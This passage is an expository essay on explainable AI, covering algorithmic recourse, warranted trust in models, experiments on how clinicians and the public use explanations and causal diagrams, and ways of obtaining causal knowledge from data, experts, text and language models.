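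In a test based on college admissions data, the researchers retrained the model on data, a third of which came from people who had acted on the advice. The acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. It didn't change for those who had followed improvement-focused recourse, in this test or in five simulated settings. The test was demanding because the researchers had set the costs so that the first two methods would recommend changing an effect of the outcome.

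They also found an exception. Suppose half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those with a degree are qualified. The model rejects only applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom lack independence. If they get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified. When these applicants make up a fifth of the new training data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to about 43%, below the model's threshold of 50%, so the model now rejects everyone with a degree.

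A degree does improve people's chances in this example, so advising only real improvements isn't always enough. But an adviser using each person's full record would have predicted the 18%, and few organisations would recommend a degree on those odds. König and colleagues also identify conditions that rule the problem out, such as the unobserved factors being drawn afresh before the person reapplies.

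Earlier causal methods mostly assumed that a person's unobserved circumstances stay the same until they reapply. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) lets those circumstances change and gives conditions under which ordinary observational data are enough to estimate the effect of an action. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes how to find recommendations that remain stable as people respond and the model changes, but it still assumes that the organisation knows the structural causal model.

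### Advice without a full causal model

Karimi and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their own method, since people rarely know the true causal model. They add that leaving causes out doesn't avoid the problem, because advice taken straight from a counterfactual explanation assumes that the inputs don't affect one another, or that people can keep the others constant without effort while changing one.

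Partial knowledge can still help. Suppose the bank doesn't know how much savings change for each extra unit of salary. If the change is r, the applicant needs a rise of 25,000 / (1 + 5r):

| Change in savings per unit of salary (r) | Pay rise needed |
|---|---|
| +0.3 | 10,000 |
| +0.1 | 16,667 |
| 0 | 25,000 |
| −0.1 | 50,000 |
| −0.2 | No rise is enough |

Savings could fall if the better-paid job is in an expensive city. If the bank knows only that a pay rise won't reduce savings, it can safely advise a rise of 25,000, though the applicant may need less. If it doesn't know even that, it shouldn't promise anything about a pay rise.

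Someone who knows which inputs cause the outcome can reject advice such as renting a box, even without knowing how strong each cause is. König and colleagues show that group-based advice restricted to causes has at least a 50% chance of producing a real improvement if the advice guarantees acceptance, there are no hidden confounders, and the model is accurate and has a threshold of 50%. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) studies advice that still works when the causal graph is uncertain.

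### People who want to contest the decision

Some people shouldn't have to change anything to get a different outcome. König and colleagues imagine someone who can't enter an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would hide the reason for the decision. This person needs a counterfactual about the model: it would have predicted a lower risk if they came from another country.

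Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, asks whether counterfactual explanations reliably reveal such reasons. Baron uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a cause, under which an input is a cause of the output if some possible change to it, with the other inputs held constant, would change the output. Every correct counterfactual explanation therefore gives some causal information about the model, because the input it changes, or the group of inputs if it changes several, is a cause of the output.

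However, the explanation may leave out other causes, because the program looks only for the smallest changes. Baron describes Alex, who suspects that a bank rejected his loan application because of his race. A dishonest bank could choose a measure of distance that counts any change of race as enormous. The program would then always find a change to income or savings that counts as smaller, and the explanation would never include race, even if changing it alone would have reversed the decision.

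The same thing can happen without dishonesty. Programs that give advice often leave out inputs people can't change, such as race and age. These are the inputs Alex most needs to know about, which is a good reason to keep advice separate from explanations meant for contesting a decision.

Baron recommends supplementing counterfactual explanations with a direct test for causes. Testing every group of inputs would be impractical for many models, since 20 inputs form more than a million groups. A complete test could also flag inputs that matter only at extreme values. An auditor could start with the inputs that would give someone grounds for a complaint, change each of them alone and together with a few others, and report every change that reverses the decision, however large the change is.

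## What users need in order to trust a model

Users need help judging when to trust a model and when to doubt it. Jaimini and Sheth want domain explanations because they think users need them in order to trust a model. But a persuasive explanation can raise trust in a bad model as easily as in a good one.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) say that a person trusts a model if the person believes it can meet a particular expectation and accepts the risk that it won't. They call the expectation a "contract", and a model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep it. A loan officer could reasonably trust a credit model to predict which applicants will default without trusting it to treat applicants of every race alike, so a question about whether someone trusts a model should specify which contract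 is meant.

Trust also requires risk. The loan officer faces a risk because a wrong score may lead to an unpaid loan. Someone who already knows the answer, or who loses nothing if the model is wrong, isn't trusting it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore object to experiments that simply ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

Reliance is a behaviour. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a doctor who relies on a medical model by accepting its predictions. People can rely on a model they don't trust, for instance because their employer insists on it. Jacovi and colleagues use "reliance" differently, for tools that nobody thinks of as having intentions, such as a stool we expect to hold our weight.

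Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose doctors trust a model because its screens look professional. Even if the model is excellent, their trust is unwarranted, because they would have trusted a bad model with the same screens just as much. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

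Distrust can also be warranted, and it is useful because people can make good use of a flawed model if they know where it goes wrong. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about one group of loan applicants, a loan officer can use it for that group, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

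### When an explanation warrants trust

Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation warrants trust only if the user understands how the model actually reached its output and finds that this reasoning matches their own idea of good reasoning. A layperson could follow every branch of a small decision tree for a medical task and still have no reason to trust it, because they wouldn't know which branches made medical sense.

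Users also need a roughly correct idea of what good reasoning is. A loan officer who thinks that people with safety deposit boxes are careful with money would approve of a model that gives 40 points for having one, even if that belief were wrong.

An explanation is evidence for an output only if it would probably have been less convincing if the output were wrong. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis for 80 patients in 100, and a language model adds a medical explanation to each diagnosis. Doctors find the explanation convincing for 98% of the right diagnoses and 95% of the wrong ones. About 78 right diagnoses and 19 wrong ones therefore come with a convincing explanation, so a convincing explanation raises the chance that a diagnosis is right from 80% to only 80.5%. If only 30% of the wrong diagnoses came with a convincing explanation, the chance would rise to 93%.

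A doctor can't tell from a single explanation which of these situations they are in. Somebody has to collect the explanations that accompany wrong outputs and check whether they look worse than those that accompany correct ones.

### Checking the reason against known causes

Causal knowledge can help justify trust in a model if the user also has a faithful explanation of it. A doctor who had seen the pneumonia model's asthma rule and knew that patients with asthma were sent to intensive care could have predicted the model's mistakes before a hospital sent anyone home. This is the best argument for using knowledge of the field to decide whether to trust a model.

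However, this only works if somebody finds out what the model actually responds to, and if the doctor knows the relevant causes and notices the conflict. An odd but accurate reason may also lead the doctor to reject a good prediction. Some models are useful because they have found a pattern that nobody can yet explain, and a user who insisted on a known cause would have to ignore them.

### Tested reliability

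Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, thinks careful testing should be enough for users to trust a model. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), he says doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work. They do so because randomised trials have convinced them that the drugs help. People also use weather forecasts without knowing what causes the rain, as long as the forecasts are right.

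The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument in 2019, which Theunissen and Browning (2022) quote in *Putting explainable AI in context*. London points out that doctors' causal knowledge is often fragmentary and uncertain. He therefore argues that careful testing matters most, and that putting explanations ahead of it harms patients and slows progress.

Shah doesn't reject explanations altogether but wants people to say which kind they need:

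- **Engineers' explanations** describe how a model works, which helps with debugging.
- **Causal explanations** say why the model's input led to its output.
- **Trust-inducing explanations** give people whatever information they need to use the model with confidence.

One explanation can serve all three purposes. Doctors use a standard equation to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from nine facts, including age, cholesterol and smoking. An engineer can see that the equation only multiplies and adds. Shah says cholesterol and blood pressure affect the heart, and the doctor can act on the result by prescribing a drug that lowers cholesterol.

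Shah defines a causal explanation as one of how the model's input produces its output, but the example Shah gives, the effect of cholesterol on the heart, is a fact about patients. The equation would give the same score even if cholesterol were harmless. Shah's second category therefore mixes facts about the model with facts about the world, as Jaimini and Sheth's domain explanation does.

#### The priest's visit

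Shah's best example against demanding explanations is a model that predicted which hospital patients would die. Its strongest predictors included a visit from a priest and a record that the next of kin was now giving consent on the patient's behalf, neither of which causes death. Doctors who want to know why a patient is dying might therefore distrust the model, even though its predictions are accurate. Shah thinks that would be a mistake, because with 24 hours left the useful response is to call the family. For that, doctors only need to know that the model was right nine of the last ten times it predicted death within a day.

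This is a good counterexample to the claim that users always need a causal explanation of the outcome. But the list of signs shows a problem that the accuracy figure doesn't. A priest often comes because somebody already expects the patient to die, and if the next of kin is giving consent, the hospital has probably already spoken to the family. The model may therefore be most accurate for patients whose families don't need a call. A better test would count only patients whose families the hospital hasn't yet contacted. The model might also start to fail if the hospital's priest began visiting every new patient.

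To choose the right test, someone therefore has to know what the model responds to and why priests visit hospitals, but the doctor on the ward may not need to know either of these things.

#### What a drug trial measures

The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than most models have met. A randomised trial measures what happens to patients when doctors give them the drug, but a model's accuracy score only measures how well its predictions match what happened under existing care. A closer equivalent of a drug trial would be to give the model to some randomly chosen doctors, then compare how their patients do with how the other doctors' patients do.

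The asthma rule could pass an accuracy test but fail such a trial. According to Theunissen and Browning, London responds to that case by saying the model was "actuarially correct" about patients under the care they received. This is true, but a hospital can't decide whom to admit on that basis.

Shah makes an exception for automated systems that deny people things such as loans, bail, housing or job interviews. In those cases, Shah wants the law to require a causal explanation so that people can check whether the decision was fair. An accurate model can still be unfair, so a good track record wouldn't show that a particular decision was fair.

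### Who built the model, and who checks it

Theunissen and Browning argue that neither an accuracy score nor a post hoc explanation means much to a doctor who knows nothing about the people behind the system. They want doctors to have "institutional explanations" that cover what the designers were trying to achieve, which patients they designed the system for, how they tested it, how medical staff contributed and who will keep checking it.

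A Google system that detected diabetic eye disease from photographs was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In real clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system performed much worse on these or couldn't read them at all. It became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. A nurse who knew only the accuracy score would have expected it to work in the clinic.

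Background information can also help a doctor judge when to be careful. If a company trained a skin cancer classifier mainly on pictures of light-skinned people, a doctor who knows this will be more cautious about its results for a patient with darker skin. Theunissen and Browning compare this to pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. Researchers had tested them in a mostly white community, and the devices later turned out to often overestimate the oxygen levels of people with darker skin.

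The explanation also has to stay up to date. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors had little other information. Eight months later, the virus had mutated, a much wider range of people were falling ill and doctors knew far more, so relying on an untested algorithm was harder to justify.

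They also describe a friend of one of them who had been through a gruelling course of chemotherapy. A system predicted that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return. The staff pressed her to accept it, but couldn't tell her how the system worked, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. She was also weighing how miserable the treatment would be, which no explanation of the model could settle.

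The weakness of this approach is that a good reputation, like a professional-looking screen, can raise trust without warranting it. Theunissen and Browning borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's observation that a consent form reassures patients because they already trust the medical profession. This explains why patients trust the form but doesn't show that their trust is warranted. An institutional explanation passes Jacovi and colleagues' proposed test only if it includes evidence, such as an independent audit, that would have come out differently for a worse model.

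A description of the algorithm applies to the model in general, but the doctor has to decide about one patient. The description helps with that decision only if it covers the kinds of patients for whom the model tends to be wrong.

Theunissen and Browning go too far in claiming that an interpretable model would probably not have helped doctors with the asthma problem, because people first noticed the problem through a readable rule.

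Tested reliability is arguably more essential than causal knowledge or a trustworthy institution. An inaccurate model isn't worth using, even if it has a sound medical reason behind it or a responsible manufacturer. But people need causal knowledge to work out which tests matter, and an institution to carry out the tests and repeat them.

### What users ask for

In 2019, Tonekaboni and colleagues surveyed clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to know which facts about the patient had led to a prediction, so that they could compare these with their own judgement, especially when they disagreed with the model. They also wanted to know when a model was likely to be wrong.

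Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products and compiled a list of questions that users ask. The questions cover the data that went into the system, how often it makes mistakes, why it gave one output and not another, and what it would do with a different input. Nearly all concern the system, so the list is better evidence that users want explanations of models than that they want causal accounts of the world. The evidence is also second-hand, because it comes from designers.

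Asking people how much they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it helps them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 97 clinicians gave heat maps high marks for clarity and trust, but the study only surveyed them.

Another of the eight studies had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding heat maps raised this to 88.5%, but that increase could have been due to chance, so almost all the benefit came from the predictions.

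### Does a justification persuade people?

An experiment from the era of hand-written expert systems comes closest to testing whether people want domain knowledge in an explanation. Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated auditing system. The system offered three types of explanation:

- A **trace** listed the steps that led to the conclusion.
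- A **strategy** explanation described the system's overall plan for solving the problem.
- A **justification** gave the reasons why a step made sense in auditing.

Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions, and justifications had the largest effect. This result supports Clancey and Swartout's finding in the 1980s that traces left out the reasons users wanted.

But Ye and Johnson measured how much explanations changed the auditors' beliefs. An explanation that makes every conclusion more acceptable also makes wrong ones more acceptable. The study had only 20 participants, all auditors, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to other people.

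Trace, strategy and justification don't correspond to Jaimini and Sheth's statistical, context and domain explanations, and none of the other experiments described here compares Jaimini and Sheth's three levels. Such an experiment would show different groups the same outputs, some of them wrong, and give each group a different level of explanation. It would then count how often people accepted the right outputs and rejected the wrong ones.

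A further group could receive deliberately faulty explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used these in 10 cases, shuffling the facts in each explanation and how much each fact had supposedly contributed to the recommended insulin dose, without telling the doctors. If doctors accept a dose just as readily with a shuffled explanation, the original explanation wasn't what warranted their trust.

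### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model if they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public, recruited through an online platform, estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

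The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two features of an apartment, and others saw one that used all eight. The model was either "clear", with its formula shown, or a black box. Another group had no model. People practised on ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

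People who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped, since the model's estimates were more accurate than people's own. People who saw a clear model were also less likely to correct its mistakes on the two unusual apartments.

In Stanford HAI's article, Shah interprets this as false trust, where people believed the model they could see into and were suspicious of the black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected instead that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, they added a note identifying certain apartments as unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear models essentially disappeared. Their explanation fits this result better, because people who trusted the model too much could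 have read the note and followed the model anyway.

In the third experiment, people estimated the price before they saw the model. Those with clear models then corrected the models' mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This suggests that hospitals could take the simple precaution of having doctors form their own opinion before they see a model's score.

None of these participants could gain or lose an apartment, so by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the experiments measure reliance more than trust. But they show that people can understand a model well enough to predict its outputs and still be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

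### Do heat maps help doctors reject a biased model?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a similar test with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

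Participants diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers deliberately used a biased model. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray each prediction was based on.

Without a model, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The model changed this as follows:

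| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

With the biased models, heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points participants had lost. Even that gain could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain.

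The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps for the age-biased model highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. In one case, some participants diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. People missed the model's real reason even though the maps pointed towards it, unlike the medically sound sentence about a lung shadow, which hides the real reason.

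The study therefore tests only part of the case for causal knowledge. The participants knew the causes of pneumonia and had a roughly accurate explanation of the model, but it came as a coloured patch over the collarbones, with no statement that the score was high because the patient looked old. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A plain sentence about age might have worked better, but the study didn't include one.

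### Do causal diagrams lead to better decisions?

Other experiments have given people causal knowledge directly, without an AI model. They are relevant to domain explanation because they test whether people can use the kind of knowledge such an explanation would contain.

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people how a new student called Jane could avoid gaining weight. One group saw only the question, another also read a short text about the causes of weight gain, and another saw the same information as a diagram with arrows. The best answer was to maintain a healthy diet. A second experiment asked 582 people how a man with type 2 diabetes should plan an evening out, with or without a causal diagram. These are the shares who chose the best answer:

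| Question and participants | No causal information | Causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, all participants | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Diabetes, people without type 2 diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |

The text about weight also did harm, reducing the share to 82.7%. The last row is based on only 23 people, so the apparent harm to people with diabetes may be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues replicated the other two results with new participants.

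Zheng and colleagues think people with experience of a subject struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe. In the repeat experiments, the diagram reduced the share of people who felt very confident about the weight question from 82.6% to 69.5%. Among people without diabetes, it raised the share who felt very confident about the diabetes question from 41.7% to 68.8%.

The diagram's content may have contributed to the mistakes about Jane. Its arrows had only plus and minus signs, so it didn't show how much each cause matters. With the diagram, more people recommended a half-hour walk every weekend (14.5%, versus 9.1% without it), which is good for Jane but probably does less than a healthy diet. This fits Jaimini and Sheth's argument that a causal link should include its strength, although the experiment didn't test a diagram that showed strengths.

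#### Showing only the relevant causes

Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, found a way to make causal diagrams useful to people who already know something about the subject. They compared a large diagram of a subject with a small one containing only the causes relevant to the question. The table gives average accuracy:

| Questions | No diagram | Large diagram | Small diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
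| Body weight (263 people) | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% |
| Twelve everyday topics, such as taxes and buying a house (300 people) | 59.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% |

In a further test on the twelve topics, highlighting the relevant part of the large diagram also raised accuracy, to 81.1%, compared with about 65% for people who saw no diagram or one without highlighting. In later experiments, even a little irrelevant information did harm, and people who chose the most complex diagrams made worse decisions. Users may therefore ask for information that doesn't help them.

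This is encouraging for domain explanation, but Kleinberg and Marsh built each small diagram from the causes behind the answer they considered best, so the diagram gave a strong hint. A system that explains its own recommendation would also select the causes that support it, whether or not the recommendation was good.

Kleinberg and Marsh found that a small diagram can strongly influence people's advice. In one question, they asked how Daniel, who likes to watch television and cook at weekends, could lose weight. Without a diagram, 96% of people advised adding vegetables to his recipes and 1% advised skipping the television commercials. When a small diagram showed a causal chain from food advertisements through diet to weight, 55% chose the vegetables and 44% chose skipping the commercials. Kleinberg and Marsh count neither answer as wrong, but they note that acting on the more direct cause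 is more likely to work when there is only one chain.

#### Why people use the information badly

Five years after the first study, *Causal information changes how we reason* (2025) again found that causal information can worsen decisions. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues gave 337 people four questions about health and retirement savings. Participants chose the best answer 61.6% of the time without causal information, 53.5% when it was presented as text and 50.1% when it was presented as a diagram.

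This time the participants also wrote down their reasons. Many had considered how easy a change would be, its side effects or their own preferences. One chose exercise because they believed doctors prescribe too much medication. Such a person may have understood the diagram, and an answer scored as wrong in the experiment may be a reasonable choice for them.

Among people who saw a diagram, those who relied only on the information in it did better. Among people who read a text, those who said it partly matched their beliefs did worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that people have trouble reconciling new causal information with their own ideas. Doctors have many ideas about disease, so domain explanations in medicine may run into this problem. But the participants were members of the public, and medical training may make such information easier to absorb.

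### "Because" and "would have"

The wording of an explanation can matter even when its content stays the same. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested two explanations of an app's decision that a driver was under the legal alcohol limit. The causal explanation was "because he drank on a full stomach", and the counterfactual explanation was that drinking the same amount without eating first would have put him over the limit. The first is causal only in that it uses the word "because", and neither uses a causal model of how the body absorbs alcohol.

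Participants read 16 of the app's decisions with explanations, then judged 16 new cases without the app's help. Other participants did the same with an imaginary app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, an unfamiliar subject for most people. This second app used the same cases with the labels changed, so "units of alcohol" became "pH".

In the first experiment, 177 people predicted what the app would decide. They considered the counterfactual explanations more helpful than the causal ones, but didn't predict more accurately with them. On average, people were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody did the task without explanations, so we can't tell from this experiment how much either version helped.

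In the second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Counterfactual explanations led to more accurate decisions overall, but causal explanations helped more when the action was unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome, as "he would have been over the limit" and "he was over the limit because" both do.

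The last two experiments reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations, so one explanation might be that somebody was under the limit because they had drunk on an empty stomach. People found these explanations much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals. Their judgements about alcohol matched the faulty app's only 42% or 43% of the time, so they usually overruled it. For chemicals, they agreed with it 52% or 53% of the time, which is close to guessing.

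Knowing the subject protected people from bad explanations, as the case for causal knowledge predicts. But the people who most need an app to explain an unfamiliar subject are the least able to tell when its explanation is wrong.

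## Where the causal knowledge would come from

A hospital that wants to give domain explanations first needs a causal model of the diseases it treats. Jaimini and Sheth's construction starts from such a model, which somebody has to build from data, expertise or text.

### One table, two answers

Data alone can't supply the causal model, as a study of kidney stones shows. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986) counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone, or smaller than 2 mm, after three months. Open surgery (treatment A) succeeded for 273 of 350 patients, and removal through a small puncture (treatment B) for 289 of 350. Splitting the patients by the size of their stones gives:

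| Stones | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B for both small and large stones, but B did better overall. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because three quarters of A's patients had large stones, which are harder to treat.

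The adjustment formula, which gave the effect of ice cream sales on drownings, gives both treatments the same mix of patients. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones:

A: 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% = 83%

B: 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69% = 78%

The adjusted figures are the right ones if doctors chose the treatment based on the size of the stones, because size is then a confounder.

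But suppose staff had measured the stones a week after treatment began, and that B works by breaking large stones into small ones. Most of B's patients would then have small stones because of B, and adjusting for size would remove B's benefit from the comparison. If similar patients had received each treatment, the unadjusted figures would be right and B would be better.

The table is the same in both stories, and data from a million more patients wouldn't help us choose between them. People can choose because they know when the measurement took place. Doctors could also assign the treatments at random and compare the results directly, but they can't do this with a condition such as diabetes.

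### Different graphs that fit the same data

Causal discovery algorithms try to work out a causal graph from data. Many of them test which variables become independent once others are held constant. On days of the same temperature, for example, ice cream sales carry no information about drownings. Three graphs predict this:

- sales ← temperature → drownings
- sales → temperature → drownings
- sales ← temperature ← drownings

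These graphs are Markov equivalent, which means that they imply exactly the same independences. Writing S, T and D for the three variables, each graph corresponds to one way of calculating the same probabilities:

P(T) P(S | T) P(D | T) = P(S) P(T | S) P(D | T) = P(D) P(T | D) P(S | T)

More days of data can't separate the three, although two of them are absurd.

An algorithm can infer some causal arrows from data. Suppose phone use and slippery roads both cause collisions, nothing else does, and drivers phone equally often on wet and dry roads. Phone use and road conditions are then independent across all trips, but not among trips that ended in a collision, because if the road was dry, the driver must have been on the phone. Only one graph of these three variables fits this pattern, so the algorithm can infer both arrows.

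There is no such trace in the kidney-stone data. If we take the percentages at face value, each pair among stone size, treatment and success remains correlated when we hold the third constant. Six causal graphs fit the data, one for each order in which the three could have arisen, and no arrow points the same way in all six.

Algorithms of this kind therefore return a set of equivalent graphs. Jaimini and colleagues note that other methods can pick out a single graph, but only by making assumptions about the equations, such as that every effect is a function of its causes plus some independent noise.

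Even the set of graphs is reliable only under further assumptions. The simpler algorithms assume there are no hidden common causes, so without a record of the temperature, they would connect sales directly to drownings. FCI, the algorithm Sani and colleagues applied to image classifiers, allows for hidden causes but leaves more arrows undecided.

Another assumption, called faithfulness, is that two variables never look independent merely because two effects cancel out. This is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful to a model. A good thermostat violates the assumption. It keeps a room at 20°C by running the heater more in cold weather, so the heater's activity and the room's temperature are uncorrelated, and an algorithm could conclude that the heater doesn't warm the room.

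The algorithms also need a lot of data. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a million ways, most of which will never appear in a hospital's records. Karimi thinks explainable AI should concentrate on causal discovery, but lists scarce data and hidden confounders among its difficulties.

### Asking experts

Experts can often identify which factor causes which when the data leave this open. The computer scientist Marta Sabou works on causal knowledge for systems such as electricity grids. In a keynote abstract, *Towards neuro-symbolic management of causal knowledge*, Sabou says that asking experts is the most reliable way to acquire such knowledge but wants automated methods to speed it up. The results are also hard to combine, because different methods produce causal claims that differ in format and meaning. For example, one source may use "distraction" for any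 lapse of attention and another only for phone use.

Factories are a promising place to start because engineers design the production lines, so they already know most of the causal links and can stop a robot to check a doubtful one. When a line fails, experts usually have to look for the cause by hand, which is slow and expensive. In *Causal Neuro-Symbolic AI for Root Cause Analysis in Smart Manufacturing*, Jaimini, Henson and colleagues apply a causal knowledge graph to the rocket assembly line used in their other work. The system is meant to explain why a part is missing, suggest how to finish the rocket anyway, and identify changes that would prevent the fault. They report no figures on how often it succeeds.

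Doctors have a harder task because nobody designed the human body and many experiments on it would be unethical. Their shared beliefs can also be wrong, such as the discredited explanation that bacteria eat the glucose in spinal fluid.

### Collecting causal claims from text

Experts have written down much of what they know, so a program could collect causal knowledge from text. Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2020) did this on a large scale in *CauseNet*. Their program began with eight well-known pairs, such as smoking and cancer, and searched Wikipedia for sentences that mentioned both terms in a pair. It extracted grammatical patterns such as "X leads to Y" from these sentences, used the patterns to find new pairs, and repeated the process. The researchers then applied the resulting 53 patterns to 733 million web pages.

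The full graph has 11.6 million causal relations, with an estimated precision of 83%. A smaller version includes only the 197,806 relations that at least two different patterns found, which raises the precision to 96%. Wikidata, a knowledge base built by volunteers, had about 95,000 causal relations, and over 80% of them gave the cause of a person's death.

Precision here means that the program read the text correctly, even if the text was false. The graph contains the false claim that vaccination causes autism, and extracting that claim from a page that makes it counts as correct. Requiring a second pattern removes many misreadings, but a popular falsehood can still pass because it will appear in many wordings. Heindorf and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their graph as a collection of "claimed" causal relations, which could be useful for studying what people believe.

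Some of the patterns also record associations as causes. Two of the ten most productive ones look for the words "associated with", and everything they find goes into the graph as "may cause". A sentence reporting that ice cream sales are associated with drownings could therefore become a causal link. The links also have no strengths or conditions, so they lack much of what Jaimini and Sheth wanted from a causal knowledge graph. *Influence of Backdoor Paths on Causal Link Prediction* (2024) adds that the patterns miss causal claims that are implied or span several sentences.

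It is hard to tell whether newer graphs are better. According to *WikiCausal* (2024), most applications need very accurate causal knowledge, but researchers had no common benchmark for graphs extracted from text, so the paper proposes one.

A more cautious design records the source of each claim. *Causals* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from news reports, with 369,184 nodes and about 1.27 million links. The graph stores observations separately from causal claims that somebody made, and connects each to its source. An explanation based on this graph could then attribute "the drought raised wheat prices" to a particular report, though the reader would still have to judge whether the report was right.

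### Predicting the missing links

Link prediction uses the existing links in a causal graph to suggest missing ones. A program assigns a list of numbers to every event and relation and adjusts the numbers until real links score higher than made-up ones. It then ranks the candidates for a missing link.

Jaimini and colleagues tested this on 764 graphs from the videos of simulated collisions. Their main measure is mean reciprocal rank, under which a test question scores 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. When the program had to name the type of event that caused another, the version with mediators scored 0.78 and put the right answer first 69% of the time, compared with 0.48 and 40% for the best method without mediators. This gain is much larger than the 5.94% in the paper's abstract.

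Mediators may account for only part of the result, and not just because the learning methods differed. As the paper defines the task, the program also receives the mediator as part of the question. For example, it might be told that a cylinder moved and that a ball hit it first, then have to work out what set the ball in motion. Knowing the intermediate step leaves much less to work out.

The tests can also leak answers. The graph stores many links in both directions, so a program may be trained on "G causes C" and then tested on what causes C. Jaimini and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test that hides every link between the known part of a graph and the part to be predicted. Adding the annotators' ratings of responsibility improved the average score for naming causes by 43% in the ordinary test and by 115% in the stricter one. However, these ratings are opinions about responsibility,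 whereas the paper defines a link's weight as the measured effect of an intervention.

Colliding objects obey the same simple physics in every video, so a program can learn from one collision what to expect in the next, but diseases are much less uniform. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* points out that training makes a predicted link more likely to be right but doesn't guarantee it. Developers can then check predictions against formal rules, such as that two events can't each cause the other, but a false claim like "ice cream sales cause drownings" would pass that check.

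### Asking language models

Language models have read much of what experts have written, and people can ask them which of two things causes the other. *Deep Causal Learning* (2022), a survey with later additions, describes an influential 2023 study by Kıcıman and colleagues, in which methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than existing algorithms at judging cause and effect between pairs of variables. They also answered 92% of a set of counterfactual questions correctly, 20 percentage points more than earlier methods, and were right 86% of the time about necessary and sufficient causes in particular cases. Today's models are far more capable, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

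Unlike discovery algorithms, a language model can use the meaning of the variables' names. Without any data, it can reject the graph in which drownings heat the air. Renaming the variables X, Y and Z would remove this advantage. The model also learned from many of the same kinds of pages as CauseNet, including false ones, and unlike CauseNet it doesn't automatically record where a claim came from.

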